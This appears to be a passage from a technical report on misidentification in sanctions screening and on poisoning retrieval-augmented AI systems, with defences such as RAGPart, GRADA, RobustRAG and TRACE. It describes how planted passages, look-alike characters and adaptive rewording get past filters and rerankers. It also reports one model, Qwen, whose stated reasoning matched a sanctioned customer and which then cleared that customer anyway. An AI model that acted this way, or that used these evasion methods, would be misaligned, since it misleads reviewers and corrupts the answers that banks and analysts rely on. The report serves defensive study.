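Researchers ran almost all the attacks described so far on their own test systems. The best public evidence about misidentification in working systems comes from sanctions screening, where banks check customers and payments against official lists of people, companies and ships. Regulators publish some of the failures, and researchers can run their own tests because the lists are public.

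Sanctions screening is a form of entity resolution. Software compares each customer with the sanctions list and raises an alert for every close match. A level-1 analyst dismisses the alerts that clearly concern somebody else and passes the rest to an investigator. If the software misses a sanctioned customer, it has made a false split, treating the bank's record and the list entry as different entities.

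Most deployed screening systems appear to compare strings, not embeddings. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, reports that these systems often use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are. The US Treasury's own search tool combines two fuzzy methods with a comparison of how names sound. Failures of string-based screening are weak evidence about embedding search, but a RAG system that relies on a bank's customer records would inherit any mistakes that screening left in them.

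### A sanctioned customer with an ordinary bank account

On 6 February 2023, a man under UK sanctions used a UK passport to open a current account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. The passport spelled his name slightly differently from the sanctions list. Such differences are common when Russian names are written in English, but the screening software did not match the two spellings and raised no alert. OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, describes the case in its notice *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026).

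The bank already had the spelling it needed in a commercial list of politically exposed persons (people with prominent public roles), which it used for a separate check. That check raised an alert the next day, but nobody began reviewing it until 20 February. The reviewer found that the customer had been under sanctions but wrongly concluded that the UK, like the EU, had removed him from its list. Staff had no explicit instruction to refer every possible sanctions link to specialists.

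The bank identified him on 24 February while investigating a related account. By then it had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, including £75,000 that reached the account after the review began. OFSI fined the bank £160,000, half of what it would have imposed if the bank had not reported itself. OFSI thought better matching software or a fuller list might have prevented the original miss.

OFSI does not call the spelling deliberate. Greenberg Traurig's law-firm summary, *UK's OFSI Imposes £160,000 Penalty on Bank of Scotland*, names the account holder as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, whom a jury convicted in 2025 of circumventing sanctions. But the trial judge, Cockerill (2025), in *R -v- Dmitrii Ovsiannikov and Alexei Ovsiannikow*, was not sure that he knew about the UK sanctions when he applied for the account. Ovsyannikov asked the Foreign Office to review them the next day. The judge also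 found no attempt to disguise the payments, which went into an account in his own name. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA, 2025) said that he and his brother had deliberately circumvented the sanctions, but it was not referring to the spelling. The case is therefore evidence of accidental misidentification, even though the customer later committed deliberate offences.

The two official accounts differ on when bank employees mistakenly thought the EU's decision also applied in the UK. Cockerill understood that this was why they opened the account, while OFSI places the mistake at the review two weeks later. OFSI's account, which is more detailed about the bank's systems, attributes the first failure to the software and the second to a person. A better name matcher could have prevented the first. For the second, OFSI's blog post about the case, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), advises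 banks to make sure front-line staff know when to escalate a concern, whom to contact and how.

Even the documents about the case spell the family's name in several ways. The court writes "Ovsiannikov" and the law firm writes "Ovsyannikov", while his brother appears as both "Ovsiannikow" and "Owsjanikow". A document search for one of these spellings could easily miss pages that use another.

### What the UK regulator's tests measured

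The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, tested how well screening systems recognise names from the UK Sanctions List. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms*, published in May 2026, gives headline recognition rates of 90% for exact names and 75% for slightly altered ones.

The FCA defines these figures as the share of alerts that identified the right party, not the share of sanctioned names that the systems caught. Suppose a system receives 100 altered names and raises 40 alerts, 30 of which point to the right person. It would score 75% despite missing 70 of the names. The FCA does not report how many names it tested or how many produced no alert, so readers cannot calculate the miss rate. It describes firms as generally effective at finding exact matches, and results improved during testing.

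Some failures came from how software imported or stored names, and several firms had to ask their supplier why certain kinds of name had produced no alert. The FCA also found customer records with missing or placeholder dates of birth, which make it harder to tell a sanctioned person from a namesake. In one of its case studies, a retail bank processed payments for a sanctioned party because its matching rules did not recognise legitimate variants of the name.

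Firms can't rely on experience to discover such gaps. Among those that reported using automated or repeat screening in 2024–25, 95% had found no true matches among their clients since 2022. A working system and a broken one would look much the same to most of these firms, so they need to test their systems with names that should produce an alert.

### A test with Turkish spellings

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) measured how many listed people a search would miss and how many more a language model would then clear by mistake. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running any model on the study data.

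The test used 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of these customers, 1,200 represented listed people under exact names, aliases, Turkish spellings and other ordinary variations. Half of these had a date of birth that matched the list, and the other half were meant to have a small error that a clerk might make. The other 11,000 customers were innocent, and included people who shared a listed person's name but not their date of birth, people with the same date of birth but only a similar-looking family name, and a general population.

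String matching raised an alert for all 200 listed people under their exact names, but for only 138 of the 200 (69%) with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Adding embeddings raised this to 148 (74%). Embeddings helped more with Turkish versions of Cyrillic names, raising the share found from 90.5% to 96%. A likely reason is that list entries for these people often include the name in its original script, which the embedding model could compare directly.

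Embeddings found 22 more of the 1,200 listed people, raising the total from 1,117 to 1,139, but they also increased alerts by 27%, from 5,823 to 7,383. A bank would have to decide whether the extra matches justify the extra reviews. The percentages may differ for real customers because software generated the spellings by fixed rules.

Huyut then gave the alerts to three open-weight language models, which a bank can run on its own computers. Under a written policy, the models were to clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly a different name. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared customers whose dates of birth conflicted with the list and sent everyone else to an investigator. The table gives the results for alerts from string matching alone.

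| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, registered analysis (of 1,117) | Listed people wrongly cleared, faulty records excluded (of 1,097) | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 0 | 0 | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 20 (1.8%) | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 (1.9%) | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25 (2.2%) | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17 (1.5%) | 17 | 0.6 |

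The models cut the investigators' workload by 31% to 98% compared with the date rule. Most of the reduction came from customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different family name. The rule could not clear these customers, but a model could detect that the names were different.

The safety result changed after the main analysis. Huyut had planned to accept a model if its miss rate was convincingly less than 2 percentage points above the rule's, and all three models passed. But the rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced the rule's 20 misses to a bug in the program that generated the customers, where 21 of the small discrepancies had been turned into real conflicts.

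The rule correctly cleared these customers under the policy. The models violated the policy by sending nearly all of these customers to an investigator, but the test gave the models credit for doing so. Without the faulty records, the rule missed nobody, and the models' miss rates could plausibly be as much as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points higher than the rule's, so none of the models passed. Two of the faulty records had already appeared in a smaller pilot, but Huyut did not investigate the misses they caused.

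The rule's perfect score also depends on the design of the test. The rule clears people only when dates conflict, and no correctly generated listed person had a conflicting date. A real sanctions list can give a wrong date of birth, and a customer can supply a false one. The rule would then clear that listed person every time. The study shows that the models add errors when dates are reliable, but not that the rule would be safe with unreliable dates.

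Each model failed in a different way. DeepSeek mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, while Gemma more often mistook variants of one name for different names. Qwen usually described the match correctly and then cleared the customer anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would find nothing wrong. Huyut recommends leaving the date check to ordinary software and having people review the alerts a model clears. Huyut ran the models with reasoning turned off, and larger or reasoning models might do better.

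String matching alone raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, over three times as many as any model wrongly cleared.

### Why three studies of language models disagree

Language models did better in two other studies. Allen and Hatfield compared four large models and four smaller ones with fuzzy matching on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses. They took the originals from US sanctions lists and used GPT-4o to write realistic variants, as well as similar names and addresses meant to belong to somebody else. On average, the large models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. The 11% is a relative gain, so if fuzzy matching found 80 of 100 true matches, the models would find about 89.

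In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists and company registers. They compared language models with the rule-based matcher used in production by OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines such lists. The best model, GPT-4o, scored an F1 of 99.0%, against 91.3% for the rules. F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches found.

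| | Allen and Hatfield | Smith and colleagues | Huyut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records compared | Organisation names or addresses | People, organisations, ships and other records | People |
| Source of variations | GPT-4o | Differences between real sources | Fixed rules |
| Compared with | Best fuzzy method | Rules set to catch nearly every match | Date rule that should miss nobody |
| False alarms | 92% fewer | 0.9% of pairs instead of 14.1% | 31% to 98% fewer |
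| True matches | 11% more found | 99.1% found instead of 99.4% | 1.5% to 2.2% missed instead of none |

All three studies found that language models greatly reduced false alarms. Their results on missed matches differ mainly because they compared the models with different methods. OpenSanctions set its rules to accept weak matches and let analysts remove the mistakes, so the rules already found 99.4% of true matches and left very few for a model to find. Fuzzy matching at the stricter cutoffs in the Federal Reserve study missed more. Even within that study, the large models gained 11% over the best fuzzy method, which included text clean-up, but about 40% over the average fuzzy method on uncleaned text.

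The kinds of name tested also matter. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because the US lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, and they used only ten countries whose main languages share the Roman alphabet. These choices removed much of what makes screening difficult. Smith and colleagues found that language models' mistakes were concentrated in cases where names were written in different scripts or the data contained small errors, such as a date that was off by one day. DeepSeek also made mistakes on small data errors in Huyut's test.

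The labels in the Federal Reserve study may also favour the models. The study labels some pairs of names as different organisations even though they are so similar that a bank might reasonably suspect a typing error. It counts a model's rejection of such a pair as a success, but a cautious bank might want an alert.

Only Huyut tested the search that finds candidates. Allen and Hatfield gave the models ready-made pairs, and Smith and colleagues used pairs that had already passed a candidate search. An F1 of 99.0% therefore does not account for matches that the search missed. About a third of the OpenSanctions pairs came from automatic merges. These were all true matches, which raised every method's score. A program that answered "same" every time would score 87.0%.

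The OpenSanctions data show why names alone are not enough to identify someone. Two men on a Pakistani list have the same name and country, and the rule-based matcher gave them a similarity score of 0.98. Their national identity numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people. Embedding cutoffs are unreliable for the same reason, because the scores of matches and non-matches overlap.

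Slow processing limits how widely banks can use language models. In the Federal Reserve study, the large models took an average of three minutes to make 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching completed in about seven milliseconds. Sending only uncertain pairs to a language model cut the time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. That may be fast enough for opening accounts, but payments often need an answer almost immediately.

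### Deliberate evasion

None of the three studies tested names deliberately altered to evade the software. Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate evasion, and the other two studies used ordinary or plausible variations of names. Their detection rates may therefore overstate how often the software would catch a customer who knows how screening works and can try several versions of a name.

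The FCA's examples of deliberate evasion involve hidden connections, not altered names. One payments firm found that intermediaries were hiding the link between card payments and sanctioned Russian banks. In another case, a shipment of controlled goods passed screening because a logistics company in a third country hid that the goods were going to Russia. In a knowledge graph, these hidden connections would be missing edges, so a system could identify every company correctly and still give a wrong answer about whether a payment is safe.

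There is little public evidence that evaders use AI for this. *Beware the Robots*, a commentary from the UK defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that AI-enabled sanctions evasion has arrived, but it mostly describes what could happen, such as software creating thousands of shell companies. Its clearest real example is an FBI warning that North Korean IT workers have used face-swapping in video job interviews. The face-swapping is meant to deceive an interviewer about identity, not to alter a stored record. The commentary quotes the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, as calling the topic "too nascent to draw conclusions".

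### Look-alike wallets and tokens

Deliberate misidentification is much better documented for cryptocurrency. On Ethereum and similar networks, people receive money at 40-character addresses. These are rarely memorised, so senders often copy them from their recent transactions. In address poisoning, an attacker creates an address with the same first and last characters as one the victim has used, then makes it appear in the victim's transaction history. A victim who copies the wrong address sends money to the attacker and usually can't get it back.

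*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong et al., 2025) reports 270 million address poisoning attempts against 17 million addresses on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain between July 2022 and June 2024. Only 6,633 succeeded, about one in 41,000, but the victims lost at least $83.8 million, or roughly $12,600 per successful attempt. An attempt costs about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain, so attackers can profit even though nearly all attempts fail.

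Some attacks also mislead victims about the asset. The attacker creates a counterfeit token with a name similar to a well-known one, then records a transfer that seems to repeat a payment the victim made. Many wallet programs can warn users about exact copies of popular names because they keep a list of genuine tokens and their contract addresses.

Address poisoning closely resembles corpus poisoning because the attacker adds a misleading record and leaves the genuine one intact. The victims were people choosing from a list, not AI systems. An AI agent that selected a recipient from retrieved transactions might make the same mistake, but Tsuchiya and colleagues did not test this. Each address is a unique canonical identifier, but this does not protect someone who checks only its first and last few characters.

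The problem has continued since the study. Etherscan, a company that runs a search service for Ethereum, compares address poisoning to an industrialised operation in *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum*. A newer study, *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse*, links 65,340 high-risk cases to losses of more than $574.8 million. This total is not directly comparable with the earlier study's, because the newer study counts address misuse more generally.

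### Headlines that miss the right stock

For company shares, the closest evidence comes from a simulation. Some automated trading systems use a language model to decide which company a headline is about and whether the news is good or bad. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) replaced some letters in company names with look-alike characters that have different computer codes. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, failed on 99% of the altered headlines. A trading system would usually fail to recognize the company and so ignore news about a stock it owns or might buy.

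The researchers also hid text in headlines to reverse their apparent meaning, which misled FinBERT 67% of the time. In this second attack, the system still identifies the company correctly but misinterprets the news about it. In both attacks, the attacker could alter headlines on only one day of a 14-month simulation and had no access to the trading system.

The two attacks reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and at most 17.7, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents. The system still made a profit, so its owner might not notice the loss. These figures come from a single simulated trading system, and a different portfolio or day could give a very different result. The failure to link headlines to stocks is likely more general, because any system that compares company names character by character could fail the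 same way.

Rizvani and colleagues do not report anyone using these attacks against a real trading system. They cite real cases of manipulated financial news, including the hacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account and a securities fraud involving the company Emulex, but those cases involved false news, not altered company names.

### Ships and records of risk

The FCA's case studies include two in which banks missed ships linked to sanctioned people. In the first, a wholesale bank had not yet added the ships' identifiers to its filters when it processed payments that mentioned the ships. Its rules were also too narrow to recognise the ship names as they appeared in the payments. In the second, a bank processed salaries for people working on such ships. Its analysts skipped mandatory checks because of pressure to meet targets.

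Both failures were the banks' own mistakes, and the FCA does not suggest that anyone had disguised a ship. In a third, less clear case, an insurer found inconsistencies in a claim connected with Russian oil, checked the ship's movements independently and reported the matter when it could not resolve its concerns. The OpenSanctions data include 7,550 pairs of ship records, but the main results do not include a separate score for them.

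The closest tests for risk records involve false news about companies. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), invented events such as the overnight arrest of a chief executive misled a trading agent in 62% of attempts on average. The experiment covered 10,000 simulated decisions about 15 real stocks. The false stories worked because they had the same signs of credibility as real ones, so a filter that checked only their content could not reliably distinguish them from real news.

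Another test, described in the survey of trading agents, had a lower success rate. AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and revised it based on the agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

Fewer people may be able to write to a bank's fraud list or a security team's threat database than to a news feed, which accepts stories from many outsiders. However, staff and software may rely on an entry in these records more than on a headline, so one false entry could do more harm. Neither trading test measured these differences, so their success rates don't show how often someone could poison a fraud or threat record.

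## Detecting, outvoting and tracing planted text

A defence against planted text can act when the system searches, when the language model writes its answer, or after somebody reports a wrong answer. Most defences look for side effects of an attack, such as odd wording, an unusual vector or disagreement with other passages. They do not check whether a text is true, so nearly all struggle with a plainly worded false statement about the right company.

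### Filters for odd wording

Early filters removed passages with high perplexity, because the first corpus poisoning attacks produced jumbled text. Fluent attacks made these filters much less useful. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 143 for ordinary documents and 989 for documents with jumbled wording aimed at Contriever. Documents that a language model had paraphrased to attract the retriever scored 74. A perplexity filter would let these through, and it might remove a genuine ledger entry full of codes and abbreviations.

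An attacker can also restrict the search to wording that stays within the filter's cutoff. The *SilentRetrieval* attack by Qian rejects any wording with a perplexity above 50. A separately written filter with that cutoff caught 94.2% of passages from Joint-GCG, an attack that doesn't control fluency, but only 8.7% of *SilentRetrieval* passages. Just under 5% of genuine passages also exceed the cutoff, so the filter was only about twice as likely to flag a *SilentRetrieval* passage as a genuine one.

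### Splitting documents and masking words

Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defences that change how the retriever scores documents. One of them, RAGPart, splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors in different combinations. It searches once for each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Fragments of a genuine document usually have similar vectors, so their average stays close to the vector of the whole document, while attack wording in one fragment has less influence on the average.

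If a document is split into five fragments and these are averaged three at a time, there are ten combinations. When two fragments contain attack wording, nine combinations include at least one of them, but only three include both. RAGPart's theoretical argument assumes that one such fragment in three is too diluted to work, so only those three combinations are harmful. If the attacker gets attack wording into three fragments, seven combinations include at least two of them and the argument fails. In experiments, RAGPart still stopped most attacks that spread their wording through the whole document.

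RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time in the top results for a question, recalculates the similarity score, and deletes any tokens whose absence lowers the score by more than a set amount. It then reranks the shortened documents.

For financial questions, the table shows how often the search returned at least one right document without an attack, and at least one planted document under the paraphrasing attack.

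| Retriever | Right document: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Planted document: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 58% | 36% | 41% | 94% | 11% | 7% |
| ANCE | 33% | 17% | 20% | 86% | 4% | 5% |
| E5 | 79% | 60% | 67% | 95% | 14% | 7% |
| GTE | 64% | 43% | 47% | 83% | 6% | 5% |

Both defences stopped most of the attack, but they harmed retrieval more than the paper's description of preserved utility suggests. RAGPart lost the right document on about one question in five. RAGMask lost it on 12% to 17% of questions, but the paper labels its two sets of results with different mask lengths, so they may come from different configurations.

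A separate test of RAGMask used masks of ten tokens. With a tolerance of 0.01, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 7%, but the share of questions with a right document also fell, from 74% to 66%. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 restored that share to 74% but let the attack succeed 49% of the time.

RAGMask may be particularly risky for names. The tokens that contribute most to a borrower's score could be its own name or registration number, and RAGMask would delete them just as it deletes an attacker's words. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not measure this risk.

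The defences also differ in when they do their computing. RAGPart does most of it in advance, but in this configuration it stores and searches ten vectors per document. RAGMask must run the embedding model while the user waits. Masking ten tokens at a time in 20 documents of 500 tokens would take 1,000 extra embeddings per question, although the system can compute many of them in parallel.

Both defences assume that the planted document is off-topic and needs extra wording to rank high. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a document placing Mount Everest in Spain could get past them. They argue that wording that dominates an average of several vectors would be hard to write, but they did not test an attack optimised against either defence.

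### Vectors that deviate in unusual directions

A different filter screens for planted documents by the direction in which their vectors differ from those of genuine ones. Xian, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024), after studying a simple attack that puts the expected question in front of the text the attacker wants retrieved. Across 225 combinations of medical questions, document collections, retrievers and planted content, the planted document reached the top two results for 58% to 100% of questions.

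The attack works because of how the embedding changes when someone adds text to a question. If f is the embedding model, q the question and p an added text whose vector is nearly at right angles to the question's, then

f(q + p) ≈ f(q) + v, where v · f(q) ≈ 0

The plus sign on the left means joining the texts. The added text moves the vector in a direction nearly perpendicular to the question's vector, so the dot product with the question barely changes. Genuine documents score much lower, which leaves the attacker a wide margin. On one set of medical questions, Contriever gave a question an average score of 3.49 with itself and 0.98 with its five best genuine documents.

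The sideways shift also gives the defender something to detect. The filter collects trusted documents for the questions it has to protect, then measures how far a new document's vector x lies from their average μ:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Σ measures how much the trusted vectors vary in each direction, adjusted to keep the calculation stable when vectors have many dimensions. Dividing by that variation gives more weight to shifts in directions where the trusted vectors vary little. If their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another, a shift of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first and 25 in the second, whereas ordinary distance would treat the two shifts as equal.

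Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection in almost all their tests, and their filter caught more than 95% of *PoisonedRAG* passages. Fluent passages are harder to detect. Qian tested two learned detectors, one using Mahalanobis distance, that caught only 32% to 34% of *SilentRetrieval* passages. A likely reason is that these passages are edited versions of genuine ones, so their vectors can stay close to those of genuine documents.

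Trusted documents can also be hard to collect. A hospital can assemble many for common medical questions, but a lender may have only one or two for an obscure borrower, which is too few to estimate normal variation. Even with enough trusted documents, the filter has a fixed false-alarm rate, because its cutoff is the score that 5% of them exceed.

### Comparing retrieved documents with each other

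Rerankers normally compare each document with the question. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) also compares the documents with each other. Genuine documents about a subject tend to overlap in content, while a planted one may resemble the question more than it does the genuine documents. In the paper's data, average similarity was 0.82 among genuine documents and 0.35 between planted and genuine ones.

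GRADA retrieves ten documents and connects them in a graph. In its best version, the weight of the link between documents i and j is

wᵢⱼ = max(sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

where q is the question and α is 0.4. The subtraction penalises documents that closely match the question. Suppose two genuine documents each have a similarity of 0.5 to the question. Using the averages above, their link has a weight of 0.82 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.42. For a planted document with a similarity of 0.9 to the question, the link to a genuine one would be 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4, which is negative, so it becomes 0. GRADA then repeatedly passes scores along the links, much as PageRank does for web pages, and keeps the five documents with the highest scores.

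With one *PoisonedRAG* passage planted per question, GRADA reduced false answers by GPT-3.5 from 55.7% to 3.0% on Natural Questions and from 59.0% to 10.0% on HotpotQA. An ordinary reranker reduced them only to 46.5% and 56.6%. GRADA took about 0.05 seconds per question and needed no extra calls to the language model.

Without an attack, the defense lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 64.3% to 50.0%. The documents needed to answer a HotpotQA question may have little in common. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose slightly.

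A similar problem can arise without an attacker when a company is little known. If the store has one record of Tarnwick Freight Ltd and six documents about Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd, the six could support each other and push out the only correct record. An attacker could exploit this by planting several passages that agree. Zheng and colleagues planted one passage instead of *PoisonedRAG*'s usual five, reasoning that software could merge near-identical copies first, but passages with different wording might not be merged. They acknowledge that GRADA relies on planted documents being a minority and weakens as their number grows. They did not test an attack designed to evade the graph.

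Hybrid search also makes the attacker pass a second test, because a planted passage has to score well on both keywords and embeddings. It adds little overhead but offers weak protection, reducing false answers from 57.5% to 52.3% in Qian's experiments. An attacker who knows the likely question can include its words in the passage.

### Answering from each passage separately

When a language model receives all the passages together, one persuasive passage can override the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) limits that influence with a method called RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage, or small group of passages, separately, and software then combines the answers.

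One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those with low counts. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the answers token by token, adding up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token based on each passage separately. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

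Suppose an analyst asks who owns a company, and three of the ten retrieved passages name the same false owner. The table shows two possible outcomes under a simplified vote.

| Company | Passages naming the right owner | Passages naming the false owner | Passages with no answer | Winner | Result if an answer needs four votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 5 | 3 | 2 | Right owner | Right owner |
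| Little known | 1 | 3 | 6 | False owner | No answer |

The vote protects the well-documented company because five passages independently name its owner. For the little-known company, seven of the ten passages are genuine, but the attacker still wins because only one of the seven contains the answer. Requiring four votes blocks the false answer but also the right one, and it works only if the attacker cannot get a fourth planted passage into the results.

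Xiang and colleagues call this limit fundamental. If useful genuine passages do not outnumber planted ones, even a person could not reliably find the right answer from the passages alone. A lender would need other evidence, such as an official register.

Grouping passages saves computation but gives the attacker more influence. If the system puts the ten passages into five pairs, it needs five answers instead of ten, but three planted passages can affect three of the five pairs and win a majority.

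Separate answering also performs poorly when the answer depends on more than one passage. For example, one document may give the company's registration number and another may list the owner under that number. In tests by Zheng and colleagues with no attack, the keyword version of RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 11 to 23 points in five of six combinations of model and dataset, and raised it by 4 points in the sixth. It was about as good as GRADA at stopping *PoisonedRAG*, but took 12.6 seconds per question compared with GRADA's 1.05.

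### What a certified guarantee covers

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, but a better attack might still succeed. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues instead prove that the quality of the answer will not fall below a value τ, whatever the attacker writes in up to k′ planted passages and wherever those passages rank. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the language model and the user's question.

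For questions with one right answer, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could certify 38%. The other 33% might also survive an attack, but there is no proof. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and could certify none. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced their success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

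The guarantee depends on how many of the retrieved passages are planted. The study concentrates on one planted passage among ten, and a certificate for that case does not apply if three are planted. The guarantee also does not cover errors in genuine passages. If most of the retrieved passages are about a namesake, the vote can return the namesake's owner with high confidence.

An analyst also cannot use a certificate to confirm that today's answer is correct. Checking the bound requires the right answer and the passages the system would have retrieved without an attack. Researchers have both for a test set, but a bank usually has neither for a live question. The 38% therefore measures only how well the defence works on questions like those tested.

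### How the defences perform against fluent passages

Qian tested hybrid search, reranking and separate answering, alone and in combination, against *SilentRetrieval*. For two configurations, Qian also rewrote the passages to get past the reranker, adding a keyword score if the configuration included hybrid search.

| Defence | False answers | False answers after the attacker adapts | Added time or relative cost |
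|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – | – |
| Hybrid search | 52.3% | not tested | not reported |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 51.2% | 120 milliseconds |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 41.5% | 44.1% | 120 milliseconds |
| Separate answers and vote, five passages | 38.2% | not tested | 5 times |
| Separate answers and vote, ten passages | 31.4% | not tested | 10 times |
| All three, five passages | 25.6% | not tested | 6 times |
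| All three, ten passages | 21.3% | not tested | 11 times |

Adapting the attack recovered about two fifths of what it had lost to the reranker alone, but only about a sixth of what it had lost to the reranker and hybrid search together. Wording is harder to find when it must rank well in an embedding model, a keyword search and a reranker and still read fluently. Writing each passage took 51 minutes instead of 15, which would not deter someone with a strong reason to target one company. Qian did not test an adapted attack against the vote or the full combination, so the lowest figures may understate what an attacker could achieve.

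When each question had one planted passage and the vote used five passages, the rate of false answers was still about half the rate at which the planted passage reached the model. A single planted passage should lose whenever two genuine passages give the same correct answer, so many questions probably had too few genuine passages that agreed, as in the example of the little-known company.

In a test of the attack's separate parts, Qian planted passages without the false sentence, and the judge still counted 21.3% of answers as endorsing the false claim. Part of every figure in the table may therefore come from the judge or the questions rather than the attack. The full combination, which also scored 21.3%, may work better than that figure implies.

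This vote can also confuse one entity with another. Qian's software groups answers as equivalent if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.85, and two different firms with nearly the same name can easily score higher than that. Votes for Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd could therefore be added to those for Tarnwick Freight Ltd. Comparing registration numbers exactly would avoid this.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

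Blocking one false answer leaves the planted text in the store, where it can affect later questions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report of a question and its wrong answer. It works as follows:

1. The retriever returns the top five texts for the question.
2. A language model judges whether each text pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether the text is true.
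3. The software removes the texts that do and searches again.
4. The process stops when five texts have passed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three datasets. It missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones. A perplexity filter missed every planted text on Natural Questions.

The RAGForensics researchers also tested two attacks that assumed full knowledge of the system. One added a sentence claiming that the text led to the correct answer, and the other inserted the correct answer into the planted text. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts. Both attacks were fairly simple, and the researchers designed them to test their own system, so other attacks might do better.

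RAGForensics finds the text that caused an answer, which may not be a text that someone planted. If the system wrongly described Tarnwick Freight Ltd using a genuine record of Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd, the judge could flag that record. Deleting it would damage the second company's file without fixing the mistaken identification. It would be safer to quarantine the text and have someone check which entity it describes and who submitted it.

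The researchers also suggest a test for errors that did not come from the store. If the system gives the same wrong answer without the suspicious texts, the language model itself is probably the source of the error.

The main weakness is that someone has to recognise the error first, and an analyst may have no reason to doubt a plausible false statement about an obscure borrower. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, because the reported answer then gives too little information about which text caused it.

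### Looking for the attacker's answer in advance

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to detect an attack before the language model answers. Their method, TRACE, looks for words that strongly influence the model in several retrieved documents. For each token i, it calculates

influence(i) = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | x)‖

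Here, x is the text, y is a stock phrase that introduces an answer, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. The influence is high if a small change to that embedding would greatly change the probability of the stock phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur across enough documents. In a second pass, it replaces the stock phrase with each recurring phrase and repeats the calculation. If influential words still recur, it raises an alert.

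In a balanced setting, averaged over three models and three datasets, TRACE caught 88% of attacks, and its output included part of the attacker's answer in 81%. It raised false alarms on 13% of questions without an attack. A stricter setting lowered this rate to about 8%.

In direct comparisons, TRACE was faster than RAGForensics and caught at least as many attacks. With Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, TRACE took 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9.0 for RAGForensics. But the comparisons used TRACE's most sensitive setting and did not include false alarms. TRACE also needs the language model's gradients, which a company using a commercial model through an API usually can't obtain.

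The detection rates are for *PoisonedRAG*'s usual five planted passages per question, which give TRACE plenty of repetition to find. The researchers did not test TRACE on attacks that plant a single document, such as *SilentRetrieval*. An attacker might also avoid repetition by wording the false answer differently in each passage.

TRACE can mistake agreement among genuine passages for an attack. Chen and colleagues found 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of tests on these questions. Voting relies on this kind of agreement, so the questions it protects best are also among the most likely to trigger TRACE.

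### False alarms when planted text is rare

When planted passages are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a store has 8 million passages, ten of which are planted, and a detector catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It will also flag about 8,000 genuine passages. Only one alert in 801 is real, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need 267 hours to check them all.

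The general formula is

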